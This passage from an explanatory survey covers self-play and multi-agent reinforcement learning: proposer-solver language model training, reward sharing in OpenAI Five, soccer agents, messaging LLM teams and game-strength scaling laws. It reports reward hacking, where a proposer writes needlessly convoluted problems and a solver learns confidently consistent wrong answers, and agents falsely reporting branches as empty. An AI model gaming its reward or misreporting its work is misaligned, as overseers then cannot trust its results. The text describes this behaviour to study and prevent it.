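Agents from each stage also completed a set of separate tasks. On a memory task, agents from the last stage did 20 per cent better than agents from the first. Agents from the chasing stage were very good at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight, but agents from later stages had lost this ability. Skill at handling objects was largely unrelated to the stage. An agent from a later stage is therefore not necessarily more capable in general.

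### When the sequence stalls

Baker and colleagues thought hide-and-seek would probably not go beyond six stages, because its objects allow only a limited number of strategies. Researchers have since tried to get around such limits with language models. One model, the proposer, writes problems, and another, the solver, tries to answer them. Both usually start as copies of the same model, so this is self-play in a looser sense. The proposer typically earns a reward for problems the solver finds hard but not impossible. As the solver improves, old problems stop earning rewards, and the proposer should have to write harder ones, much as forts led seekers to use ramps.

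The comparison fails where the proposer can earn its reward too easily. A proposer can make a problem hard simply by making it convoluted, whereas seekers cannot see through a wall and have to find a real way into the fort.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, observed this in unusually long training runs. Their solver was a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every proof. It had 3,323 target problems, and the proposer wrote a related, simpler problem for each one the solver had not yet solved. When the proposer's reward depended only on how hard the solver found its problems, more than 80 per cent of the proposer's problems eventually had conclusions with several alternatives linked by "or", compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the targets. The solver had more solvable problems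 to practise on, but it solved fewer of the targets.

The remedy was a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scored each new problem for clarity and relevance to its target. The proposer's reward became the product of this score and the difficulty score, so it gained little from a problem that was hard but useless. To compare the methods over long runs, Bailey and colleagues fitted the curve

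R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R is the share of targets solved after C attempts, R₀ the share at the start and A the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid marks the midpoint of the rise, and B determines its steepness. The fitted ceiling was 67.1 per cent with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it. Since fitted ceilings varied by about 1.1 per cent when the researchers left out half the data at random, this difference is not much larger than the uncertainty. But the version with the Guide was also ahead at every point in the actual training.

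The full method's ceiling was 7 per cent higher than that of reinforcement learning on the targets alone. After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had solved more targets than a related 671-billion-parameter model solved with four attempts at each.

Other versions of the experiment stalled for different reasons. When the proposer could not see the unsolved targets, it wrote many hard problems, but the solver did no better than it did without a proposer. A proposer that never learned helped only until the solver had mastered the kinds of problem it wrote. With another learning algorithm, the solver began to answer almost the same way every time, so it solved each problem either always or never. The proposer earned no reward in either case, so it stopped learning too.

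Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, attribute stability mainly to which problems enter training, not to how the reward scores them. In their experiment, the proposer wrote Python programs and the solver predicted what each would print. A strict filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter, the solver's accuracy rose from about 0.14 to between 0.67 and 0.71 under all three reward combinations tested. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 0.01 under all four combinations tested.

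One of the rewards ignored the correct answer and gave the solver more points the more its 16 answers to a problem agreed. Without the filter, the solver learned to give consistent wrong answers. Rewarding correct outputs instead did not help, because the training data filled up with programs with ambiguous outputs. In a small artificial language that rules out such ambiguity, a solver with this reward stayed at its starting level without the filter. The filter is therefore most important where the environment does not guarantee a definite answer.

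Pu and colleagues also let a fixed share of the faulty programs through. At 5 per cent, the gap between how much the solver agreed with itself and how often it was right rose from 0.16 to 0.44 in training, while its accuracy on test problems hardly changed. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20 per cent, but 0.004 at 40 per cent. The gap may therefore reveal a problem that test scores miss. However, these results come from separate runs with different filters, so they do not establish how much warning an engineer would get within one run.

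A proposer can also settle on a narrow range of problems. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, found that most of this narrowing took place between the first and second of five training rounds, and that measures of repeated wording did not detect it. To counter this, they blocked a random 15 or 25 per cent of the proposer's vocabulary and changed the selection with every batch, so that the proposer could not rely on fixed phrases.

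With 8-billion-parameter models, forbidding 25 per cent raised the solver's average score on mathematics tests from 39.4 to 43.8. With 4-billion-parameter models, the same restriction lowered the score from 38.3 to 36.5, but forbidding 15 per cent raised it to 39.3. The restriction hurt performance when a larger model wrote problems for a smaller one. A setting that prevents stalling in one pair of models may therefore not work in another.

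*R-Diverse* (2026) also attributes collapse to problems that only appear varied, and proposes a penalty that uses a memory of earlier problems. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu describe collapse as what happens by default unless engineers work to prevent it. Their evidence includes the study by Pu and colleagues, so the two sources are not independent. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that training loops need some outside check or data, but that nobody has established the minimum amount.

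Training can avoid collapse and still stop making progress. In one of Pu and colleagues' stable runs, the solver learned rapidly from new problems for 160 steps, then more slowly from repeated practice on old ones until about step 440, when it stagnated. Late in training with the strict filter, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's problems passed. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that self-play generally stagnates because the data a system makes for itself stops containing anything more that it can learn.

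One way to supply new material is to create more games, in which the rules decide who wins. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write two-player zero-sum games. A second model independently programmed each game from the same description, and the researchers rejected the game if the two versions ever produced different outcomes. They first trained smaller models on games that a larger model had played against itself. With the number of recorded games fixed, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 raised one model's average on 13 reasoning tests from 59.1 to 63.5. With all 29 families, recording more than about 1,000 games brought almost no further gain.

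The models then played against themselves, which added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. This gain depended on how the algorithm estimated the expected result of each game. An older method kept a separate running average for each version of a game, but most versions came up only a few times. With it, scores usually peaked within the first 40 updates, then fell well below their starting level and stayed there for most of the run.

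## How teammates learn to divide work and share information

Competition gives a team reasons to change its strategy, but its members must still learn who does what. A shared reward does not show which members earned it, and researchers have tried several ways to address this credit assignment problem.

### Sharing part of the reward

One of them was OpenAI Five's team spirit setting, written τ. Berner and colleagues calculated each hero's reward as

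rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where ρᵢ is the reward the hero earned itself and ρ̄ the average over all five heroes. With τ at 0, each hero keeps only its own reward. With τ at 1, all five receive the average.

Suppose one hero dies holding off enemies while a teammate collects 500 gold. Under OpenAI's weights, the first hero loses 1 point and the teammate gains 3, so the average reward across the team's five heroes is 0.4.

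| Team spirit | Hero that died | Hero that collected the gold | Each other hero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.58 | 2.22 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The hero earns a higher reward by sacrificing itself than by retreating, if nobody would gain or lose anything in the retreat, only when τ exceeds about 0.71.

Sharing has a drawback, however, because a hero's reward then depends on things it did not do. If the five heroes' own rewards vary independently and by the same amount, teammates account for about 2 per cent of the variance in a hero's reward when τ is 0.3, 10 per cent when it is 0.5 and 80 per cent when it is 1. A beginner that is still learning to hit a target therefore gets a much clearer signal from a low setting. Berner and colleagues saw this pattern in small-scale tests, where heroes that shared nothing learned fastest up to a TrueSkill rating of about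 125, but a team spirit of 0.5 was best by ratings of 150 and 175. They expected full sharing to be best later still, but the runs were too short to test this. In its 2018 post, OpenAI described raising team spirit from 0 to 1 during training.

The professional commentator Blitz compared the result to "five selfless players". The engineers had built much of that selflessness into the reward formula. But the formula doesn't specify when a hero should sacrifice itself or for whom, so the coordination still counts as emergent.

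### How much the heroes had to infer

OpenAI also pointed out that the heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel. Alex Irpan, who discussed the system in a blog post that summer, had expected teamwork in Dota 2 to require some communication, but concluded that cooperative behaviour "isn't that surprising" given how much information each network received. Each hero's input included the position, health and abilities of every teammate, so its network could infer what the others had just done. For example, if a teammate lost mana (the energy that spells consume) and one of its spells became temporarily unavailable, it had cast that spell.

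The shared policy strengthens his objection, because each copy of the network already contained the rule its teammates used to choose actions and received almost the same observations. It lacked only their separate memories, a few of their inputs and the random element in each choice. In the final system, the copies also shared some information directly. At one stage of processing, each copy compared a quarter of its values with those of the other four and kept the highest in each position. OpenAI's remark about communication described an earlier version and is not quite true of the one that beat OG.

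The heroes' plans fit together. Berner and colleagues added outputs that estimated whether each hero would soon help to destroy a particular enemy building. For several buildings in the first game against OG, all five heroes' estimates were high and all five joined the attack. For a few other buildings, the estimates for one or two heroes stayed low, and the recording shows that those heroes were busy elsewhere on the map.

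A designer can remove the credit problem by giving one network control of every unit on a team. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition*, used this approach for Lux, a strategy game in which a team can grow to 1,000 units. Their network received the whole map as an image and produced an action for every square. Other algorithms split the team's expected reward into a part for each agent, or estimate how the result would have changed if one agent had acted differently. Chen and colleagues considered these methods impractical for hundreds of units that constantly appear and die.

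Workers in Lux learned to stand in a diagonal row that held territory and blocked the enemy, and when one died, another nearby filled the gap. Chen and colleagues attribute such strategies to individual decisions "without any explicit coordination mechanism". That description overstates the workers' independence, because a single network computes every decision from the same image and is therefore itself a coordination mechanism. The diagonal row resembles a chess player's arrangement of pawns more than an agreement among workers.

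### Soccer players with separate networks

DeepMind's simulated soccer is better evidence that independent learners can become a team. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained 32 players, each with its own network, in two-against-two matches. Each match ended with the first goal or after 45 seconds. They drew the four players for every match at random, so no player could rely on a familiar partner. The networks were not entirely unrelated, though, because a player whose expected win rate against a chosen rival fell below 47 per cent could inherit the rival's parameters, along with slightly altered training settings.

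Liu and colleagues worried that if they relied on a team reward and one player learned a reasonable policy first, the teammate's experiments would mostly get in the way, and it would learn not to try anything. They added small individual rewards for running towards the ball and for moving it towards the opposing goal. Neither reward encourages passing, and too much weight on the first makes both players chase the ball. The same process of copying and alteration, which favoured players that won matches, adjusted the weights. The weight on running towards the ball soon shrank relative to the others.

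At first the players rushed at the ball and crowded around it. Later, teammates spent more time at least five metres apart. The total number of passes stayed flat throughout training, so anyone tracking only that number would have seen no progress. But passes over more than ten metres increased until they were as common as interceptions over the same distance.

Two further tests examined whether the players were responding to each other. In the first, the researchers replaced part of a player's observation with plausible alternatives and measured how much its choice of action changed. After about 5 billion steps of training, the teammate's position began to matter more, and it mattered more than either opponent's position. The second test gave a player the ball, with both opponents in front and a teammate to the left or right. After 5 billion steps, 100 trials produced no successful passes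 with the teammate on one side and 31 with it on the other. After 80 billion steps, there were 76 and 56 successful passes, and interceptions had fallen from 100 and 90 to 24 and 27. Players therefore don't need to share a policy to work as a team, at least when each can see where its teammate is.

### Language models that choose when to talk

Agents that work on separate copies of a task cannot see one another, so they can coordinate only through what they communicate. Designers of language-model teams usually decide what that should be in advance, by appointing a manager or fixing the order in which agents speak, but Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, left the decision to training.

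In one set-up, four agents share a policy, a small language model. Each has a private history and its own copy of the task. One tool sends a message to a single teammate or to all of them, and another opens unread messages. The agents have no assigned roles and work asynchronously, without taking turns. They get no reward for messaging itself and may ignore messages they receive. The agents receive new random names for every problem, which prevents the policy from learning to defer to a particular name.

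The team reward is

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × min(1, T / T_max))

where S is 1 if at least one agent gives the correct answer and 0 otherwise. T is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the team generated, and T_max is its allowance. A team that succeeds with half its allowance scores 0.875. A failing team scores 0 however much it writes, because a charge for failures would reward it for giving up early. Jha and colleagues also decided against averaging the agents' individual results. They reasoned that an average would encourage agents to solve the problem separately and then argue their way to a consensus.

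Eight teams attempt each problem independently, and the algorithm compares them with a team-relative advantage:

A_g = (R_g − R̄) / (σ + ε)

Here R_g is the reward of team g, R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two teams score 0.9 and six fail and score 0, the mean is 0.225 and the standard deviation is about 0.39. Each successful team has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failed team about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

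Every token a team member generates receives the team's advantage, whether or not it helped. Pointless remarks occur about as often in successful teams as in failed ones, so their effects on training cancel over many comparisons, while habits that are more common in successful teams become more likely. This method is simple but inefficient, especially for larger teams, where each agent's actions explain less of the result and its learning signal is therefore noisier.

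### Pooling private numbers

In the first task, each of the four agents receives a number between 1 and 99, and the team must produce all four numbers in ascending order. Sorting is trivial once an agent has the numbers, but no agent can succeed alone because each starts with only its own.

Teams solved 1.6 per cent of the test problems before training and 93 per cent after 200 updates. Jha and colleagues compared them with teams that could send the same messages but whose members were rewarded only for their own correct answers. Those teams solved 13 per cent. A third policy, trained to imitate everything successful teams did, solved 35 per cent. Its training examples included redundant messages, and it learned nothing from failures.

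The winning way of communicating developed gradually. At the start, about half of the teams included an agent that never sent its number, and most other teams relied on messages to individual teammates. Partway through training, agents switched to broadcasting to everyone, often repeating themselves. By the end, about 80 per cent of teams used exactly one broadcast per agent. The share of agents that checked their messages before sending their own number fell from 20 to 0.4 per cent.

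In the early training records, the few teams with one broadcast per agent succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that used direct messages on the same problem with the same policy. Broadcasting spread because the team-relative advantage rewards this kind of difference.

With individual rewards, agents became more likely to stay silent. An agent's number was useful only to its teammates, so sending it earned the sender nothing. Sending it could even slightly hurt the sender, because the algorithm compared each agent with all 32 that attempted the problem, including its teammates, so a teammate's correct answer lowered the sender's relative standing. Over the last 50 updates, silent agents answered correctly 5.6 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent for agents that sent messages, but teams with a silent member succeeded about 6 percentage points less often.

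In their written reasoning, the silent agents mentioned reward or credit in only 1 per cent of turns and planned to send the number in 47 per cent. This does not support describing them as selfish. Often a teammate's message arrived while an agent was still writing its opening reasoning, and the agent turned to its inbox and never sent anything. Near the end of training, 54 per cent of agents interrupted in this way stayed silent, compared with 16 per cent of the others. Training with individual rewards could not correct this habit. Under the team reward, agents cut their opening reasoning from more than 700 words to about 65 and sent their number before any message could interrupt them.

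A forecaster could have predicted from the rules alone that individual rewards would fail, since no agent gains by sharing. How the agents shared when they succeeded is harder to derive. They settled on four broadcasts, although three direct messages to one collector would have carried all the necessary information, and they could have chosen the collector by a simple rule such as the lowest-numbered name.

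The prompt had already suggested broadcasting to the agents, and this may have been decisive. It explained that they needed to share their numbers and gave an example broadcast in which the private number was forty-two. The example's request, "Please share your own assignment", still appeared in 23 per cent of late messages, and forty-two accounted for a quarter of all misstated numbers. All the policies received similar instructions, so the prompt cannot explain why the team reward did so much better.

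There was also only one training run for each kind of reward. Jha and colleagues tested every finished policy six times, but this only measures how much results vary between tests of the same policy. Training runs with identical set-ups can also differ widely, as in Straka and colleagues' work on Generals.io, where some runs stalled for most of a day before improving. The gap between 93 and 13 per cent is large and the records explain it well, so another run would probably reproduce it. The exact figures and the timing of the switch to broadcasts are less certain.

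### From four agents to sixteen

Jha and colleagues trained the policy with four agents and also tested it with larger teams, without further training. It beat the policy trained with individual rewards by 85 percentage points with six agents, 55 with eight and 18 with twelve. Every method did poorly with sixteen agents.

A short calculation shows why size makes this task harder. Suppose one agent's number reaches another with probability q, where success includes sending, reading and recording it correctly. In a team of N, an agent needs N − 1 such transfers. If they succeed independently, it obtains every number with probability q^(N−1). The team needs only one agent to manage this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of success is at most

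N × q^(N−1)

or 1, if this product is larger.

| Reliability of each transfer (q) | Limit with 4 agents | Limit with 16 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 56% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 86% | 0.8% |

The limit falls below 100 per cent when q is under 0.63 with four agents, or under 0.83 with sixteen. A level of reliability that is harmless in training can therefore rule out success in a larger team.

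These are upper limits, and actual success can be much lower. If q is 0.9, each member of a team of sixteen has only a 21 per cent chance of collecting all the numbers. The formula also treats q as fixed, although reliability probably falls as teams grow. One broadcast from each agent produces 12 deliveries in a team of four and 240 in a team of sixteen. Each agent must also keep track of who has reported, and the number of possible combinations rises from 8 to 32,768. Memorizing a response to each combination is impractical, so the policy needs a general rule, such as waiting until every other agent has reported.

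Even in teams of four, 71 per cent of the failures remaining late in training involved an agent that had received all the numbers but wrote at least one incorrectly. A forecaster can therefore predict before training that sufficiently large teams will fail unless reliability keeps improving. But predicting the size at which they fail requires knowing q, which depends on what the agents learn.

### When agents could manage alone

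The second task was a maze of 391 rooms with one exit among 27 dead ends. Each agent explored its own copy, and the team succeeded as soon as any agent reached the exit. Because an agent can succeed without help, the fair comparison is with N independent agents. If each finds the exit with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises quickly with N even without communication.

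Messages helped the agents divide the search. Every copy of the maze listed the doors in the same order, and agents that could not communicate tended to start with the same door. They did much worse when the exit was behind the third door. Communicating agents announced which branch they were taking and which ones they had finished, and their success hardly depended on where the exit was.

Teams of four that communicated found the exit in 90 per cent of tests, compared with 80 per cent for teams of four trained to search independently. The advantage, about 9 percentage points, was no longer statistically significant after Jha and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. With six agents, the advantage was 7 points and remained significant after the correction. With eight, it almost disappeared because independent agents nearly always found the exit. Teams of four whose messaging tools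 had been removed succeeded in 70 per cent of tests, but comparing against them overstates the benefit of communication because they began with a policy that had learned to search with messages.

Communication also introduced a new way to fail, because agents sometimes reported that a branch was empty when they had seen only part of it. When an agent read such a report about the branch containing the exit, its team succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for other teams.

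Little of this teamwork emerged from reward alone. The agents first imitated scripted explorers that claimed branches and reported dead ends, and they kept the same two message templates throughout later training. Teams already succeeded 85 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning began. Without the demonstrations, trained teams reached only 14 per cent, no better than four solo learners. Individual rewards worked as well as the team reward, at 91 per cent, because teammates' reports help each agent find the exit. A team reward is therefore not always necessary, but it is the safer choice when the designer does not know whether a task creates a conflict of interest.

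### Cooperation between self-interested agents

Agents with different owners may have no common reward. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions under which such agents still learned to cooperate. The agents played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both earned 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 2 points and the other lost 1. Defecting therefore earns a player 1 point more than cooperating in any single round, whatever the other player does, and two ordinary learners trained only against each other ended up defecting.

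Cooperation appeared when the opponents varied. Each learning agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a simple player with five fixed, randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learners were not told whom they faced, so they had to infer this from the opponent's moves and adjust during the game. The researchers call this in-context inference because the agent adapts to the history it has seen while its network stays the same.

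An agent that adapts in this way can be exploited, for example by an opponent that never cooperates after the agent defects but cooperates 60 per cent of the time after the agent cooperates. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by 1 point now, but it raises the chance that the opponent cooperates in the next round by 0.6, which adds an expected 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points. The agent therefore does best by cooperating in every round but the last. With this strategy, which game theorists call extortion, the opponent averages 1.4 points a round while the agent averages 0.2.

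Weis and colleagues traced these steps in separate experiments. They first trained an agent only against the simple players, and it learned to find a good reply to each within a single game. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort the frozen one. Finally, they let two extorting agents train against each other. Each cooperated just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other, and both moved towards full cooperation.

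The result depended on the training conditions. When the researchers removed the simple players, the learners defected. They also defected when the researchers identified their opponent at the start of each game, apparently because they no longer needed to learn to adapt during play. With one of the two learning algorithms, some pairs that started as extorters began to cooperate and later fell back into defection, depending on the random starting point.

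Repetition also matters, and its absence may help explain why individual rewards failed in the number-sorting task. In a repeated game, players can respond to a defection in the next round. The agents in this task could not respond that way when one of them withheld its number, because the problem ended and the next one used new names and numbers.

Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could produce cooperation among large language models, which already adapt to their input and are trained on highly varied data. But their experiments tested small networks on one game with two possible moves. Large models would also often be able to identify the other player, which was enough to prevent cooperation in these experiments.

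## Forecasting playing strength from compute

Researchers can often forecast how well a self-play system will play, although they can seldom tell from the rules and rewards how a team will divide its work. They train a series of small systems, measure the strength of each, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, that relates strength to the amount of computation used in training. Some scaling laws use network size or the amount of data instead. If the formula holds for larger systems, a laboratory can estimate the result of an expensive run before paying for it.

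### From Elo ratings to a power law

Strength in a two-player game has no natural unit, because a player's results depend on the opponent. The Elo system, familiar from chess, gives each player a rating r, chosen so that player i's expected score against player j is

Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or an expected score of 91 per cent. Predictions depend only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change them.

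The same predictions follow from an older formula, the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength γ:

Eᵢ = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

The two formulas agree if r = 400 log₁₀ γ. For example, a player three times as strong as its opponent scores 75 per cent and has a rating lead of about 191 points.

Now suppose that ratings form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of training compute C, so that r = c log₁₀ C plus a constant. Dividing by 400 gives log₁₀ γ = (c/400) log₁₀ C plus another constant, and therefore

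γ ∝ C^α, with α = c/400

Strength is then a power law in compute, meaning that it grows as a fixed power of it. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out that some power laws had gone unnoticed because researchers had plotted Elo ratings, which turn them into straight lines. When these strengths go into the Bradley-Terry model, the constants cancel:

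Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + (Cⱼ/Cᵢ)^α)

The forecast depends only on the ratio of the two agents' compute budgets. With α at 0.55, an agent with twice its opponent's compute is 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as strong, and its expected score is 1.46/2.46, or about 59 per cent. With ten times the compute, it is 3.55 times as strong and scores about 78 per cent. Every tenfold increase in compute adds 220 rating points, so a steady rise in rating requires compute to grow exponentially.

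### Hex, Connect Four and Pentago

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) tested such forecasts on Hex, a two-player game in which players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex is convenient because a larger board makes it harder without changing the rules. Jones used AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, to train about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Ratings came from games between 2,800 saved versions of these models. The whole study took only about 600 GPU-hours.

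Jones recorded the best rating any model reached at each amount of compute. As compute increased, these ratings stayed near random play, then rose in an almost straight line and flattened at perfect play. On the rising part, ten times the compute added about 500 points on every board size. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so a 9×9 board needed roughly 100,000 times as much as a 3×3 board.

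Curves fitted to small boards also predicted results on larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as Jones added more board sizes to the fit. A forecaster can therefore sometimes extrapolate to a harder game as well as to more compute. Jones had wondered whether strength would jump when a model learned some key insight. Jones found no such jumps, but cautioned that this might be true only of games with such simple rules.

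Compute used during play could partly replace compute used in training. An agent with ten times the training compute could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search. Forecasting from training compute alone therefore requires assuming a fixed amount of search per move.

Jones noted, as a rule of thumb, that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. A simple model gives the same result. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 2,000 numbers and the other 1,000, each of the 3,000 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the games. This is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry model with α at 1. Jones suggested that a Hex agent may have a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, and that the agent with the better strategy wins, but the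 match between the model and the rule might also be a coincidence. The match is only approximate, because a slope of 500 points implies that an agent with twice the compute wins 70 per cent of games.

Other games do not fit the simple model. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. They trained each combination of settings six times from different random starting points, and rated 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago. With ample training, strength grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. With limited compute and the best network size for each budget, strength grew as compute to the power 0.55 in both games. The exponents were this similar even though a Connect Four player never has more than 7 moves to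 choose from, while a Pentago player can have 288.

These two exponents also determine how to divide compute between network size and training. If strength grows as N^0.88 for a network of N parameters, and as C^0.55 with compute C when the network is the best size for that compute, then the best size must grow as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. A laboratory with ten times the compute should therefore train a network about four times as large and use the rest for more training. The best agents in both games were about the size this formula predicts. The formula also implies that DeepMind should have used networks up to a hundred times larger for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, but Neumann and Gros did not test this extrapolation to much bigger games and a different type of network.

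The straight line ended where agents approached perfect play. Connect Four agents within about 10 points of a perfect program gained almost nothing from more parameters. Researchers know where this limit lies in Connect Four because a program can calculate the best move in every position. Nobody knows where it lies in a game like Dota 2, so a forecaster can't tell how much further the straight part of the curve will extend.

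Neumann and Gros also looked for a substitute for ratings, because rating agents requires very many games. Forecasts for language models usually rely on test loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts data it has not trained on. For Connect Four, the researchers generated positions by random play and had the perfect program label them. Large networks predicted the results of these positions hardly better than small ones, although the large networks were much stronger players. Small networks were worse at predicting the best moves than a guess that treated all legal moves as equally likely.

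### Why an exponent from one game may not fit another

By the calculation of Neumann and Gros, Jones's results for Hex correspond to an exponent of roughly 1.3. The difference from 0.55 matters a great deal in practice:

| | α | Score with twice the compute | Score with ten times the compute | Compute needed for odds of ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 59% | 78% | 66 times |
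| Random-number model | 1 | 67% | 91% | 10 times |
| Hex | 1.3 | 71% | 95% | 6 times |

Neumann and Gros could not explain the gap. It might come from the games or from the networks, since they varied only the width of their networks, while Jones varied both width and depth. How strength is measured also affects the result somewhat. Elo assumes that strength is transitive, which is not true of every game, so Jones checked the result by rating each agent only on games against one top agent. The curves kept their shape, but the slope increased from about 510 to 600 points, which would put α at 1.5.

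A forecaster therefore has to measure the exponent for each new game by training several small systems on it, rather than reuse the exponent from an old game.

A scaling exponent can give wrong forecasts even for the game it was fitted to. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained agents on checkers and Oware, a seed-capturing board game. Ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point, then fell. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would have predicted further improvement instead of this decline.

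Their explanation starts from how often each position occurs in play. In Connect Four and Pentago, these frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, best known from word frequencies, under which the nth most common position occurs about 1/n as often as the most common one. The pattern arises because all games begin from the same position but branch into thousands of different positions after a few moves.

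Michaud and co-workers proposed that language models learn separate skills in order of how often the skills are needed, and that each skill takes up a fixed amount of capacity. A larger model learns more skills, but the additional ones are rarer and improve performance less, which produces a power law between size and performance. AlphaZero partly fits this theory. Its networks evaluated the most frequent positions most accurately, even though these come early in the game and are the hardest to solve by calculation. But accuracy declined gradually for rarer positions, whereas the theory predicts a sharp cut-off.

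Checkers and Oware are different because pieces leave the board during play, so many games end in the same few, nearly empty positions. These positions become some of the most frequent, yet they matter little because a search can usually find the right move without the network's help. Large Oware networks predicted them better than small networks did, but were worse at predicting opening positions, which matter far more. The largest network learned the openings early in training and later partly forgot them.

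Neumann and Gros suspect that networks learn endings at the expense of openings because the values of ending positions never change. The value of an opening position shifts as the players improve, so a network has to keep relearning it. This explanation is plausible but untested, and in 2022 they had attributed the same failure in Oware to the format of the network's input. They believe that removing late positions from the training data would not solve the problem, because the harmful skills do not coincide exactly with late positions. A forecaster could check in a small run whether late positions are unusually frequent, but this is a weak warning sign because it is based on only two examples.

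### When scores jump

These results all concern games between two opponents. Many reinforcement learning tasks have no opponent, and researchers usually measure progress on them by average return. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) explains why average return can rise unevenly even when the agent learns steadily. In the video game StarPilot, an agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 more for reaching the end of the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but little more to average 15 or 20, so the curve steepens because of the scoring.

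Hilton and colleagues replaced the return with what they call intrinsic performance: the smallest amount of compute with which any model in the same family reaches that return. If the cheapest way to average 15 points takes 10¹⁶ operations, every agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁶. With this measure I, the results for models with N parameters and E steps of experience followed

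I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

where the other symbols are positive constants fitted for each task. Each term on the right stands for one possible bottleneck: the network may be too small, or it may have too little experience. The formula is useful for choosing the size of a network. It cannot forecast a score that no agent has yet reached, because converting compute into a score requires finished runs at that score.

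Hilton and colleagues found ordinary measures that changed smoothly for two tasks. In CoinRun, a game in which an agent either collects a coin or gets nothing, the measure was the ratio of failures to successes. In a one-against-one version of Dota 2, it was derived from TrueSkill ratings. Both measures are essentially odds, of failing a level or of losing to a given opponent, much like the strengths in the Bradley-Terry model. The Dota 2 fit became worse at high ratings, perhaps because this family of models was approaching its performance limit. They chose the one-against-one game to save computation, so their result does not cover teams.

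Tasks with similar scaling exponents can also need very different amounts of training. The exponents relating the best network size to compute were similar for Dota 2 and for a simple task of recognizing handwritten digits, but a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 to use compute efficiently. This may be partly because an agent has to look further ahead in Dota 2. When Hilton and colleagues lengthened the horizon in the digit task, the experience needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy rose roughly linearly with it.

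### A test at a hundred times the compute

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether scaling laws fitted to small runs could predict much larger ones. They used StarPilot and Craftax, a game of exploration and combat. Both are single-agent tasks, so the study involved neither self-play nor teammates.

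The researchers still calculated Elo ratings. They tested every agent on the same 1,024 levels and treated each level as a match between two agents. The agent with the higher return won, no matter how large the difference was. If evaluators counted the bonus for finishing a StarPilot level as 100 points instead of 10, average returns would jump once agents began finishing levels, but most matches would have the same winner.

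Zheng and colleagues fitted their performance laws to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations. They then trained agents with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ operations and compared the results with the forecasts, in Elo points above a policy that acts at random:

| | Forecast | Result | Error in expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot, 10 times the compute | 1,152 | 1,111 | 6 points too high |
| Craftax, 10 times the compute | 2,043 | 2,088 | 6 points too low |
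| StarPilot, 100 times the compute | 1,393 | 1,312 | 11 points too high |
| Craftax, 100 times the compute | 2,267 | 2,186 | 11 points too high |

The last column gives the error in percentage points. An error of 11 points means that an agent as strong as forecast would have scored 61 per cent against the real agent, instead of 50.

Average return was much worse for forecasting. In StarPilot, a straight line fitted the average returns of the small runs but extrapolated poorly. In Craftax, a straight line did not fit even the small runs, and its forecast for 10¹⁸ operations was far off.

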